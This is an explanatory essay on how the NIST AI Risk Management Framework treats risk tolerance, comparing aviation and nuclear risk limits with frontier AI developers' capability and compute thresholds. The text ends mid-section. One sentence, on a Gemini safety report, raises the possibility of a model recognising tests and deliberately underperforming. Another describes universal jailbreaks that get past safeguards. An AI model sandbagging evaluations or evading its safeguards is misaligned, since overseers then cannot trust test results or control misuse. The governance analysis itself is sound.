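# Capability thresholds as statements of risk tolerance under the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

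## What the AI RMF says about risk tolerance

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US Department of Commerce agency, develops measurement methods and technical standards. In January 2023 it released the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, a voluntary guide for organizations of any size and in any sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. The framework divides the work into four functions. Under Govern, an organization sets its policies and assigns responsibilities. Under Map, it works out where and how a system will run and what could go wrong there. Under Measure, it tests the system and analyses the risks, and under Manage, it decides how to respond to them. Each function has numbered subcategories, such as Map 1.5, written as outcomes for the organization to reach. A companion website, the AI RMF Playbook, offers voluntary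 suggestions for each subcategory, and organizations can use as many or as few as they like.

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several have published safety frameworks, which are company policies for managing severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. These policies rely heavily on capability thresholds, which are model abilities, defined in advance, that the developer says make additional safeguards necessary. Developers use tests called capability evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. The US government also runs such tests. In a March briefing, NIST (2026) described how its Center for AI Standards and Innovation assesses models for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological abilities, partly under agreements with frontier developers.

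NIST tells organizations to keep risk within a tolerance but does not set the level. A capability threshold is a limit that a developer has set publicly. Whether that limit can serve as the tolerance level depends first on what NIST means by risk tolerance and what an organization must do with it.

### Risk, risk tolerance and residual risk

NIST defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, a definition adapted from ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management. *Govern*, a page of NIST's Playbook, describes a typical way to combine the two, which is to multiply estimated impact by estimated likelihood and place the score on a scale as simple as red, amber and green. A statement that gives only an event's severity or only its likelihood does not describe a risk in this sense.

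NIST defines risk tolerance as an organization's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". The wording goes back to ISO Guide 73, a vocabulary of risk terms. It describes an attitude without setting a standard for it, so a reckless company has a risk tolerance just as a cautious one does. The definition also refers to the organization's own objectives, although much of the harm from a failure may fall on people outside the organization. NIST mentions the level of risk that is acceptable "to organizations or society" but doesn't explain which should prevail when the two differ.

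ISO defines residual risk as the risk that remains after treatment. For a frontier developer, treatment consists of safeguards such as misuse filters, access limits, monitoring and security for the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The same model can therefore carry very different residual risks, depending on who can access it and which safeguards are in place. NIST gives a second definition in Manage 1.4, where residual risk is the sum of all unmitigated risks. Taken literally, this leaves out whatever remains of a risk that safeguards have reduced but not removed. The ISO definition is more useful for AI models because their safeguards seldom remove a risk altogether.

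### The passage on tolerance

NIST covers risk tolerance in one short section, numbered 1.2.2 in the PDF and 1.1.2 in the web edition, NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023). Organizations can use the AI RMF to prioritize risks, but it "does not prescribe risk tolerance". The acceptable level of risk depends heavily on the context, application and use case. Law and regulation can influence it, as can the policies and norms of system owners, industries, communities and policy makers. NIST expects tolerances to change over time and accepts that two organizations may have different ones because their priorities and resources differ.

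Under the AI RMF, an organization should first follow any existing regulations and guidelines on risk criteria and tolerance in its sector, discipline or profession (some industries, such as nuclear power, have numerical ones). Where no established guideline exists, NIST tells the organization to "define reasonable risk tolerance" itself, but gives no test of reasonableness. NIST's *Map*, the Playbook page on the second function, advises considering different sources of risk, such as financial, operational, safety and reputational ones, and different levels from negligible to critical, but doesn't specify how much risk to accept.

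The AI RMF leaves the level of risk tolerance open, with good reason. It has to serve a bank that screens loan applications, a hospital and a laboratory that trains frontier models, and no single level would suit all three. NIST is also not a regulator, and a number that sounded binding would be out of place in a voluntary guide.

But NIST acknowledges in the same section that until someone works out how to specify a risk tolerance for some uses of AI, a framework of this kind may be "not yet readily applicable" to reducing the risks there. NIST does not name these uses, but they most likely involve rare, severe and unprecedented harms, because nobody has past frequencies from which to estimate how probable such harms are or what people have been willing to accept. Frontier developers wrote their safety frameworks to address these same harms.

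Elsewhere NIST gives somewhat different advice for the same problem. Under Measure 1.1, an organization documents the risks it will not or cannot measure. In the Playbook, NIST suggests that an organization may consider a "no-go" for a system if its risk is prohibitively difficult to map. NIST also cautions, in its discussion of measurement, that failing to measure a risk properly does not imply that the risk is either high or low. A developer that cannot estimate the chance of a catastrophe could therefore cite NIST to justify noting the gap and continuing, canceling the project, or concluding that the framework does not yet fit its case.

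### Where the undefined level comes into use

Several subcategories depend on an organization's risk tolerance. Govern 1.3, for example, calls for procedures to determine the needed level of risk management activities "based on the organization's risk tolerance". The organization has to state that tolerance under Map 1.5, which reads in full, "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented."

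The Playbook's fullest guidance on risk tolerance is under Map 1.5. NIST suggests that an organization identify its own "maximum allowable risk tolerance" and not deploy systems that exceed it, or retire them early if they are already running. Risk tolerances should inform each "go/no-go" decision about continuing development or deployment, and these decisions should be independent of stakeholders' vested financial or reputational interests. EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a commentary from a US privacy advocacy group, highlights the advice to stop or decommission systems that exceed the maximum as a key recommendation of the Map function.

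Under Measure 2.6, the organization demonstrates that the system it wants to deploy is safe, that its residual negative risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance", and that it can fail safely. This subcategory is the closest of all to a pass-or-fail test of risk, but the organization sets the limit itself when it documents its risk tolerance under Map 1.5.

Manage 1.1 then calls for a decision on whether the system achieves its purposes and whether development or deployment should proceed, without mentioning risk tolerance. NIST's *Manage*, the corresponding Playbook page, refers to the standard practice of weighing a system's negative risks against its benefits. This differs from checking the risks against a fixed limit, because a large enough benefit can outweigh a risk above the limit. Under Manage 1.2, the organization ranks risks for treatment by impact, likelihood and available resources.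 Under Manage 1.3, it plans a response to the high-priority risks, and the listed options include accepting a risk as well as mitigating, transferring or avoiding it. Under Manage 1.4, it documents the residual risks to downstream acquirers and end users, two groups that would not include most victims of an engineered epidemic.

A hypothetical case shows how much room this leaves. Suppose two developers have built equivalent models with the same safeguards, and both estimate a residual risk of 1 in 1,000 per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. They differ only in how high a likelihood of such an event they will accept.

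| Step | Developer with a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 per year | Developer with a tolerance of 1 in 100 per year |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.3 | Plans extensive testing and review | Plans lighter testing and review |
| Map 1.5 | Records 1 in 10,000 | Records 1 in 100 |
| Measure 2.6 | Finds the risk ten times too high | Finds the risk ten times below the limit |
| Manage 1.1 | Holds the model back until better safeguards cut the risk | Proceeds with deployment |

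Both companies have completed every step, and a third with a tolerance of 1 in 10 could do the same. The word "reasonable" in section 1.2.2 is the only part of the procedure that would mark that figure as too high. NIST does not set an upper limit in the Playbook either. It writes there that risk tolerances range from negligible to critical, and explains "critical" as risks that can lead to irredeemable human, reputational, financial or environmental losses.

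NIST advises organizations to give more oversight and resources to systems for which their tolerance is lower, so the third company could also justify doing less work. Under Measure 1.3, organizations also consult domain experts, users and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". A high tolerance therefore makes the test in Measure 2.6 easier to pass and reduces the checks on whether the estimate of residual risk is sound.

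In the Playbook's suggestions for Manage 1.2, NIST recommends that organizations regularly review their risk tolerances and recalibrate them as needed, using information from monitoring. This is sensible for a technology that changes quickly, but it also means that a developer whose model fails under Measure 2.6 can bring the risk within tolerance by either lowering the risk or raising the tolerance. NIST does not rule out either option.

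The AI RMF does not prescribe a level of risk tolerance, but its procedure still has some value. Once a company has recorded its tolerance, colleagues or auditors can point out when it acts inconsistently with it. Under Govern 2.3, executives take responsibility for decisions about risk, which makes it harder for them to leave an awkward figure to the technical staff. Outsiders may be less able to use the recorded tolerance, because Map 1.5 requires an organization to document it but does not require publication.

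### The instruction to stop

In one place, Section 1.2.3 on prioritizing risks, NIST does say when work on a system should stop. If a system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels", development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". NIST gives three examples: significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are actually occurring, or "catastrophic risks are present". This recommendation goes further than anything in the subcategories. It covers development as well as release, and NIST does not expressly make it depend on the organization's own tolerance.

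A developer can judge the first two examples by looking at events, because harm is either under way or about to happen. The third example concerns a risk. NIST's definition of risk includes a probability, but the sentence doesn't specify one. One developer might estimate a one-in-a-million chance that its model contributes to a deadly pandemic, and another might estimate a one-in-ten chance. It is unclear whether a catastrophic risk is "present" in both cases or only in the second.

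NIST almost certainly did not mean that every probability above zero counts. Every developer of a sufficiently capable model would then have to stop, since none can show that the probability is exactly zero, and NIST warns at the start of the same section that attempts to eliminate negative risk entirely can be counterproductive. If only probabilities above a certain level count, a developer needs to know that level, and the only source for it in the AI RMF is the risk tolerance the developer set for itself.

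NIST also does not define how severe a harm must be to count as "catastrophic", whether by number of deaths, sum of money or any other measure. Work may resume once the risks are "sufficiently managed", which again presupposes an acceptable level of risk. The sentence appears in the introductory part of the document and none of the subcategories repeats it, so a company that works through the four functions item by item may never see it. It does count against a developer that has already concluded that its model poses an unacceptable risk of catastrophe and wants to continue anyway, but it does not help a developer reach that conclusion.

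### The state of the revision

NIST is revising the AI RMF. The framework's home page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, carried a notice of the revision in June 2026, and NIST had listed the revised version among its upcoming work in the March briefing. A note on the web edition of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) refers to the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025, which tasked the agency with eliminating references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. This is the known reason for the revision, and it is unrelated to risk tolerance.

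Section 1.2.2, Govern 1.3, Map 1.5, Measure 2.6 and the four subcategories of Manage 1 contain no such references. The instruction clearly affects Govern 3, which concerns workforce diversity, and probably Map 1.2, which concerns the demographic diversity of the people who establish a system's context. A revision limited to these deletions would leave the treatment of risk tolerance unchanged. NIST could change more than the White House asked for, but it appears to have published no draft by early December 2026, and the January 2023 wording remains current. NIST plans to update the Playbook only after it updates the framework.

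A change in official vocabulary makes newer documents harder to find. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Jennifer Dickey's *AI by any other name?* points out that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), which the agency last modified the day after the order, still uses the AI RMF's old name.

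NIST has meanwhile used the new vocabulary in a draft on a topic closer to capability thresholds. The draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which NIST released for public comment on 24 November 2026, covers how to measure uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that comes from using a model. Better measurements would improve one input to a risk estimate, but a developer would still have to decide how much risk to accept. Separately, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so the public could not check whether it sets an acceptable level of risk.

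## What a complete statement of risk tolerance contains

The AI RMF tells organizations to define their own risk tolerance but gives no example of a complete statement. NIST's cybersecurity guidance includes some examples, and aviation and nuclear power regulators have used numerical limits for decades. These sources use four overlapping terms, which writers on risk often use interchangeably.

### Appetite, tolerance, threshold and acceptance criteria

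Risk appetite is the most general of the four. The NIST report *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the types and amount of risk an organization will accept, "on a broad level", in its pursuit of value. Senior leaders set it, often in a sentence without numbers. A retailer might say that it wants as few disruptions as possible to the websites its customers use.

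Risk tolerance applies that appetite to a particular part of the organization. In NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), a companion report, the retailer's regional managers may permit website outages of up to 4 hours for no more than 5% of customers. Quinn and colleagues advise giving tolerance statements clear, measurable boundaries where possible.

The two reports define tolerance differently. Quinn and colleagues follow ISO Guide 73, the source of the AI RMF's definition, but their version refers to readiness to bear the risk that remains after the organization has responded to it. This ties tolerance to residual risk, which the AI RMF does only later, in Measure 2.6. The companion report uses a definition from the White House budget office, "the acceptable level of variance in performance relative to the achievement of objectives". Tolerance in this sense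 is how far an organization may fall short of its own targets.

A risk threshold is a limit on acceptable risk, stated as a likelihood and a severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, treats the AI RMF's "risk tolerances" as another name for risk thresholds. NIST's definition is looser, since a readiness to bear risk is not itself a limit. But Measure 2.6 has organizations check residual risk against their tolerance, which they can do only if the tolerance is a limit of some kind.

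A risk threshold is one kind of risk acceptance criterion, which is any condition under which an organization or regulator accepts a risk. Other examples are that the operator uses the best available technology or that the people affected have consented. Koessler and colleagues count capability thresholds as a separate type of acceptance criterion, because a developer may proceed if its model falls below the threshold or if adequate safeguards are in place. A developer can therefore base a decision on a capability threshold without stating how much risk it tolerates.

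NIST's own examples blur this distinction. One of its sample tolerance statements requires a government agency to patch the most critical software flaws in its most important systems within 14 days. This is a sensible rule about a safeguard, but it specifies neither a harm nor a likelihood, so an agency could comply fully without knowing how much risk it was accepting.

### A test with six parts

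To compare an estimate of risk with a limit, a developer has to know exactly what the limit covers. The test below is this reference's own synthesis. It draws mainly on the survey of other industries by Koessler and colleagues, and no standard sets out the parts in this form. A complete statement of risk tolerance gives:

1. the harm in scope, including who suffers it and which causes count
2. the severity of that harm
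3. the likelihood that the organization will accept
4. the unit of exposure, such as a year, a model or a flight-hour
5. the baseline, meaning whether the limit applies to absolute or marginal risk
6. what follows if the risk exceeds the limit.

How strict a risk limit is depends on its scope. US regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for the risks from explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, which is close to the sum of the old limits. A developer that accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe from each of biological misuse, cyberattack and loss of control has likewise accepted about 3 in 10,000 overall. Scope also includes geography. US nuclear regulators consider the population within 50 miles of a plant when they assess the risk to groups of people, but an AI model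 available online could contribute to harm anywhere. The developer must also decide which causes count, for example whether to include harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI as well as harm from criminal misuse.

The unit of exposure also affects how much risk a limit allows. A limit of 1 in 10,000 per model becomes roughly 6 in 10,000 a year for a company that releases six models a year, if the risks are independent. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period may suit the business cycle, but they note that a group might need several years to develop a biological weapon, so the harm could fall outside the period.

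The baseline is harder to settle. Absolute risk is the whole risk that a developer's models pose, whatever other developers do. Marginal risk is the risk those models add to what other available AI systems already pose. Suppose five companies offer models that help an attacker equally well. Withdrawing any one model would change little, so each company's marginal risk is near zero, even if the five models together have made an attack much more likely.

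Koessler and colleagues use "marginal risk" more broadly, to mean the increase in risk that AI causes over some baseline. They usually prefer this measure for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. They acknowledge that the right baseline is often unclear. It could be a world without AI, one with competitors' current models, or one that also includes models competitors are about to release. The last choice could lead every company to behave recklessly because it expects the others to. Koessler and colleagues also advise stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means many more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

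The last part, what happens if the risk exceeds the limit, makes the statement a commitment. Koessler and colleagues describe consequences short of a ban, such as further testing or a duty to notify the board or a regulator, who might have a veto. NIST's companion report also allows system owners and managers to revisit the tolerance if they cannot bring a cybersecurity risk within it. Revisiting the tolerance may be harmless for an office network, but it gives outsiders little protection against a risk of mass casualties.

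### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

The US Federal Aviation Administration limits the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely to one in a billion per flight-hour. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the research organization SaferAI, converts this to one catastrophic event in 114,155 plane-years. The conversion assumes that an aircraft flies every hour of the year, which no airliner does. Because the limit is per flight-hour, it also allows more such failures each year as people fly more.

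Koessler and colleagues take two limits for the UK nuclear industry from the regulator's 2020 guidance. A risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000. The table compares the aviation and nuclear limits with NIST's retailer example.

| Part | US aviation | UK nuclear power | NIST's retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
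| Harm in scope | Failure conditions in an aircraft | Death of a member of the public | Website outages |
| Severity | Prevents continued safe flight and landing | One death | Up to 4 hours, for up to 5% of customers |
| Likelihood | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 | Missing |
| Unit of exposure | Flight-hour | Plant-year | Missing |
| Baseline | Absolute | Absolute | Absolute |
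| If the risk exceeds the limit | The manufacturer must change the design to win approval | Above the lower limit, the operator must reduce the risk; above the upper one, the risk is unacceptable | Not in the statement |

The aviation and nuclear limits have all six parts, although some come from the surrounding regulations rather than the number. Both use an absolute baseline. A nuclear plant's operator cannot subtract the deaths a coal plant would have caused in its place, although the regulator may well have considered coal when choosing the limit. The retailer's statement sets no limit on how often an outage may happen, so a manager could allow one every week and stay within it.

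A limit on the risk to one person also doesn't limit how many people a single accident can kill. If 100,000 people live near a plant and each has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance per year of dying because of it, small accidents might kill one resident every ten years on average, or a single accident might kill all 100,000 once in a million years on average. The risk to each resident and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases, but most people would regard the two cases very differently.

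Regulators handle this with frequency-fatality (F-N) curves. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. The regulator draws a limit that slopes downward, so accidents that would kill more people must be rarer. An operator plots its estimates on the same chart and must reduce the risk wherever the estimates are above the limit.

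The slope expresses how much extra weight the regulator gives to large disasters. In the Dutch nuclear industry, the limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in deaths requires the accident to be a hundred times rarer. If the regulator cared only about the expected number of deaths, ten times rarer would be enough.

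ONR, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, similarly pairs severity with likelihood for radiation doses. The upper dose level for a person outside the site is 1 millisievert for faults that begin more often than once in 1,000 years, 10 millisieverts for faults that begin between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 years, and 100 millisieverts for rarer ones. An AI developer could likewise set one tolerated likelihood for an attack that kills ten people and a much lower one for an attack that kills a million.

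### As low as reasonably practicable

In the wide region between the UK's two nuclear limits, a risk is not forbidden, but the operator must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The duty comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". According to ONR's consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), inspectors apply the same tests under either phrase.

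The operator may stop adding safeguards only when the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a plant poses a risk of 1 in 50,000 a year to its neighbors, and a new filter would halve it. If the filter costs £2 million and the reduction in risk is worth £1 million, the filter would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP the operator would probably still have to install it, because a cost of twice the benefit is not grossly disproportionate, but could refuse if the filter cost £100 million.

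Under the UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP*, a risk in the middle region is acceptable only if the applicant clearly demonstrates that reducing it further is not reasonably practicable, so staying below the upper limit is not enough. A single threshold gives a company no reason to reduce a risk further once that risk is below the threshold.

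Koessler and colleagues report complaints that ALARP is vague, encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which reviewed UK nuclear regulation for the government, found in 2025 that many stakeholders wanted a fresh look at how regulators apply the principle, partly because people disagree about what "reasonably practicable" means.

The taskforce also called for a review of guidance and a revised tolerability of risk. ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) presents the draft principles as part of the response, and the law firm Burges Salmon's *ONR launches consultation on updated Safety Assessment Principles* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected publication date of the final version. The two figures from 2020 are good examples of a complete limit, but they may not remain the UK's limits for long.

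### Risk to the organization and risk to society

A statement can meet all six parts of the test and still leave out harm to nearly everyone the product might hurt. Suppose a frontier developer writes that it will accept at most a 1% chance per year of losing more than $1 billion in fines, lawsuits and lost business because of misuse of its models, and that it will suspend sales if the estimated chance rises above 1%. The statement includes a harm, a severity, a likelihood, a unit, an absolute baseline and a consequence. It also satisfies the AI RMF's definition of risk tolerance, which mentions only the organization's own objectives, and the company could record it under Map 1.5.

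The AI RMF covers harm to people and ecosystems as well as to organizations, and the glossary by Quinn and colleagues includes effects on individuals, other organizations and the nation in its definition of cybersecurity risk. But the sample tolerance statements in the companion report are all about an organization's own operations, such as its websites, laptops and software patches. The definition of tolerance doesn't require an organization to set a limit for the wider harms it has identified.

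*Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), the first draft of a revised NIST guide, describes how to manage technology risks in the context of an organization's mission and business objectives. NIST's 22 October announcement of the draft, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), includes AI among those technologies. The guide is meant to help organizations express risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other business risks. The revision also gives more attention to risk capacity, usually understood as the most risk an organization could absorb.

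An organization's losses may be a fair guide to the harm done by ordinary software, because customers leave and courts award damages, but they are a poor guide to the harm done by a catastrophe. A company worth $50 billion cannot lose more than $50 billion, so an accident that costs the world $100 billion could look the same in its accounts as one that costs $10 trillion. Insurance widens the gap between the company's losses and the harm it causes. NIST's companion report correctly lists insurance as a way to transfer cybersecurity risk, but a policy that pays the developer after an epidemic does not make the epidemic less likely.

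Campos and colleagues avoid this problem by defining risk tolerance as the total level of risk from AI systems that *society* is willing to accept. Their definition suits severe risks to the public better than NIST's does, but it means a company cannot determine its risk tolerance by consulting only its own executives. Because the two definitions can lead to different answers about the same model, a document that uses the term "risk tolerance" should specify whose losses it includes. The common phrase "societal risk" isn't specific enough, since safety engineers often use it more narrowly for the risk that one accident kills many people.

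### Three value judgments

Evidence about the size of a risk cannot establish how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues identify three trade-offs that anyone setting a limit has to make.

A complete statement of risk tolerance includes how to weigh harms against benefits. People accept more risk from activities that benefit them more, and regulators have tried to work out how much more. Some look at the risks people take voluntarily, for example by driving. Maritime regulators calculated how much benefit should accompany each expected death. They measured benefit by company revenue and took the ratio from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI if much of its value lies in scientific discoveries that earn the developer little. It also doesn't show who benefits, and a person killed in an attack may never have used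 the model.

Most regulators seem to have avoided the calculation by copying limits from other industries or countries. This may explain why so many use the same figure of 1 in 1,000,000 a year for the death of an individual. They agree much less about large accidents. For the transport of dangerous substances, UK authorities consider an accident with 1,000 deaths acceptable at 1 in 1,000,000 a year. For fixed installations and tunnels, Swiss authorities consider such an accident unacceptable at 1 in a billion a year. UK authorities therefore accept a probability a thousand times higher than one that Swiss authorities reject. The activities differ, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

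Another judgment is how to account for the cost of safeguards. A regulator can allow for high costs by setting a looser limit, but it then accepts the extra risk even from companies that could have reduced it cheaply. Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), it can instead keep a firm upper limit and consider costs only for risks below it. For a frontier developer, the cost of a safeguard includes delay and lost customers as well as engineering, so a tolerance that allows for "reasonable" costs could become very loose in a competitive market.

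Finally, a statement of risk tolerance should specify how the developer will treat uncertainty when comparing its estimates with the limit. Otherwise, the choice will fall to whoever writes the assessment. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year and a developer's best estimate is 1 in 20,000, but its experts consider anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 400,000 plausible. The model meets the limit on the best estimate but not on the pessimistic one. Using the best estimate risks approving a dangerous model, while using the pessimistic one risks withholding a safe model. Koessler and colleagues recommend a margin of safety that grows with the scale and irreversibility of the harm. ONR's draft similarly calls for conservative assumptions where the evidence is uncertain, and it lets inspectors concentrate on the hazard itself when they know little about the risk.

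### Whether such limits can transfer to AI

Experts debated this question at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, in a session that the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute organized. The participants included people from the nuclear and aviation industries, Google DeepMind, Meta and SaferAI. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* records that some objected that probabilistic limits like those for aircraft would be difficult to set for frontier AI. They said the systems are new and keep changing, there are few past incidents, and a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to estimate its risks easily. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

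The reply is somewhat persuasive, but the British history also shows how long the process can take. HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, traces its guidelines on tolerable nuclear risk to a recommendation in the 1986 report of the inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. That was 30 years after the country opened its first nuclear power station at Calder Hall, and HSE described the use of the word "tolerable" for industrial risk as new even then. AI developers probably won't have three decades of slow growth to settle the matter.

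The objection is also mostly about estimating risk, which is a separate task from deciding how much to accept. A lack of incident data makes it hard to tell whether a model's risk is above or below 1 in 10,000, but it doesn't prevent a company or a government from choosing 1 in 10,000 as the limit. A developer that releases a model without a stated limit has still accepted some level of risk. Campos and colleagues argue that developers already set their tolerance implicitly through the safeguards they choose, and that most outsiders can't tell what that tolerance is.

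Still, a precise number could mislead if no one can estimate the risk to within a factor of a hundred. Participants at the OECD session warned that quantification can hide the value judgments in a threshold. One alternative is a qualitative limit. Koessler and colleagues give the example of proceeding only if the risk is deemed low, but note that regulators very rarely use such rules. This is understandable, because two companies could interpret "low" quite differently, and the rule would leave each to set its own risk tolerance, as the AI RMF already does.

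Campos and colleagues propose a short-term compromise of describing the harm in words and putting a number only on its likelihood. Their example is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a large language model "enables an actor to damage critical infrastructure". This is much easier to write than an F-N curve, and it covers harm to the public. It includes a likelihood and a unit of exposure, and elsewhere they specify the consequence of exceeding the limit, which is that development stops until controls are sufficient. The severity is vague, since "damage" could mean a brief local power cut or a national blackout lasting weeks. It is also unclear whether the 10% applies to one company's models or all models together, and whether a model "enables" an attack that the attacker could have carried out with a competitor's product.

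## What developers' capability thresholds say and leave out

Frontier developers have mostly described dangerous abilities without giving a likelihood of harm, which a complete statement of risk tolerance would include. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All but those of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA contained capability thresholds. The companies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

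### The parts of a capability threshold

A capability threshold consists of a risk model, a described ability, evidence that a model has the ability, and the safeguards the developer will then apply. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, includes a threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them.

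In the risk model, some people want to kill on a large scale, most of them lack the expertise to make a suitable weapon, and an AI model that supplies the expertise lets more of them succeed. In a 2025 revision, Anthropic wrote that its risk model involved large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for almost any request, than from theft of the model weights.

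The described ability covers the help the model gives, which is one link in the chain. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a general method for choosing that ability. Google identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then sets each threshold, which it calls a Critical Capability Level, at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause that harm. The threshold doesn't include the rest of the chain, such as the number of would-be attackers and their access to laboratories.

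Developers gather the evidence through capability evaluations. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025), Anthropic measured how much the model helped novices, how well it automated acquiring a pathogen, and how accurately it answered a public set of biology questions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also covers tests by outside organizations and the possibility that the model recognized tests and deliberately underperformed.

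Neither company's biological threshold includes a pass mark. Anthropic once relied on tests that it specified in advance, but in October 2024 it replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from the threshold, because fixed tests could miss new risks or prove too cautious. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely much more on quantitative benchmarks. Outsiders can check a benchmark score more easily than an argument, but the score only measures performance on a test. A model that answers 80% of biology questions correctly could carry a high or a low risk of an attack.

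The last part is the safeguards. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving protections it calls ASL-3. These include classifiers that screen for dangerous content and access controls for trusted users exempt from the classifiers. Anthropic also maintains security controls and pays people who report weaknesses.

A developer can fill in all four parts without deciding what likelihood of attack it will tolerate. It could estimate a likelihood for each step of the risk model and set the threshold where the overall likelihood becomes too high, but the published wording doesn't show whether it did.

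### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is a limit on the computation used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, uses 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model.

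Computation is a practical measure because a developer can forecast it before training starts, and two people who count it should get about the same answer. But it doesn't measure a model's abilities, which also depend on the data, the training methods and later improvements. A newer model can therefore match an older one with far less computation.

Developers have tried to correct for this by counting "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the methods. In Anthropic's example, a threefold increase in computation and a threefold improvement in efficiency make a ninefold increase in effective compute. Under its October 2024 policy, the company ran a full set of evaluations after every fourfold increase, or after six months of improvements to a finished model. A model with twice the computation and methods twice as efficient would therefore have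 been due for testing.

Anthropic used that rule to decide when to test a model, and the test results then determined the safeguards. Google still uses size in a similar way. It decides whether a new version of a model needs a full assessment by considering the version's size, origin, input and output types, and general benchmark scores. Using computation to decide when to test is sensible, but a compute threshold is even further from a statement of risk than a capability threshold, because it specifies neither a harm nor an ability.

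### Two thresholds in sequence

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) clarifies where a tolerated level of risk would fit. The Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, reports that developers typically use two types of threshold, one after the other.

An *enabling capability threshold* identifies an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the developer released the model without additional safeguards. This is what most people mean by a capability threshold. Once a model crosses this threshold, the developer applies an *acceptable deployment threshold*, which determines whether it may release the model with its safeguards in place. The developer can apply a similar threshold to further training.

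Suppose a model can help a science graduate make a known pathogen, but its filters stop 999 of every 1,000 dangerous requests. The model has crossed the enabling capability threshold regardless of its filters. Whether it meets the acceptable deployment threshold depends on whether the company will accept the harm that could come from the one request in 1,000 that gets through.

The acceptable deployment threshold is therefore the natural place to state a risk tolerance. It corresponds to Measure 2.6 in the AI RMF, where an organization checks residual risk against its tolerance. But developers describe this threshold much more vaguely than they describe abilities. According to the Forum, OpenAI considers whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risk", and Microsoft considers whether they "effectively reduce potential harms". Amazon is a little more specific, requiring safeguards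 that "appropriately mitigate the risks", for example by preventing malicious users from reliably drawing out the dangerous ability.

The Frontier Model Forum doesn't specify how much frontier AI risk is acceptable. It lists the question as part of its members' continuing work and writes that answering it requires public debate as well as technical expertise. This is a reasonable position for an industry body, but its members are releasing models before the question is settled.

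### Biological weapons in the current frameworks

Nearly every developer with capability thresholds has one for biological weapons, so the wording is easy to compare.

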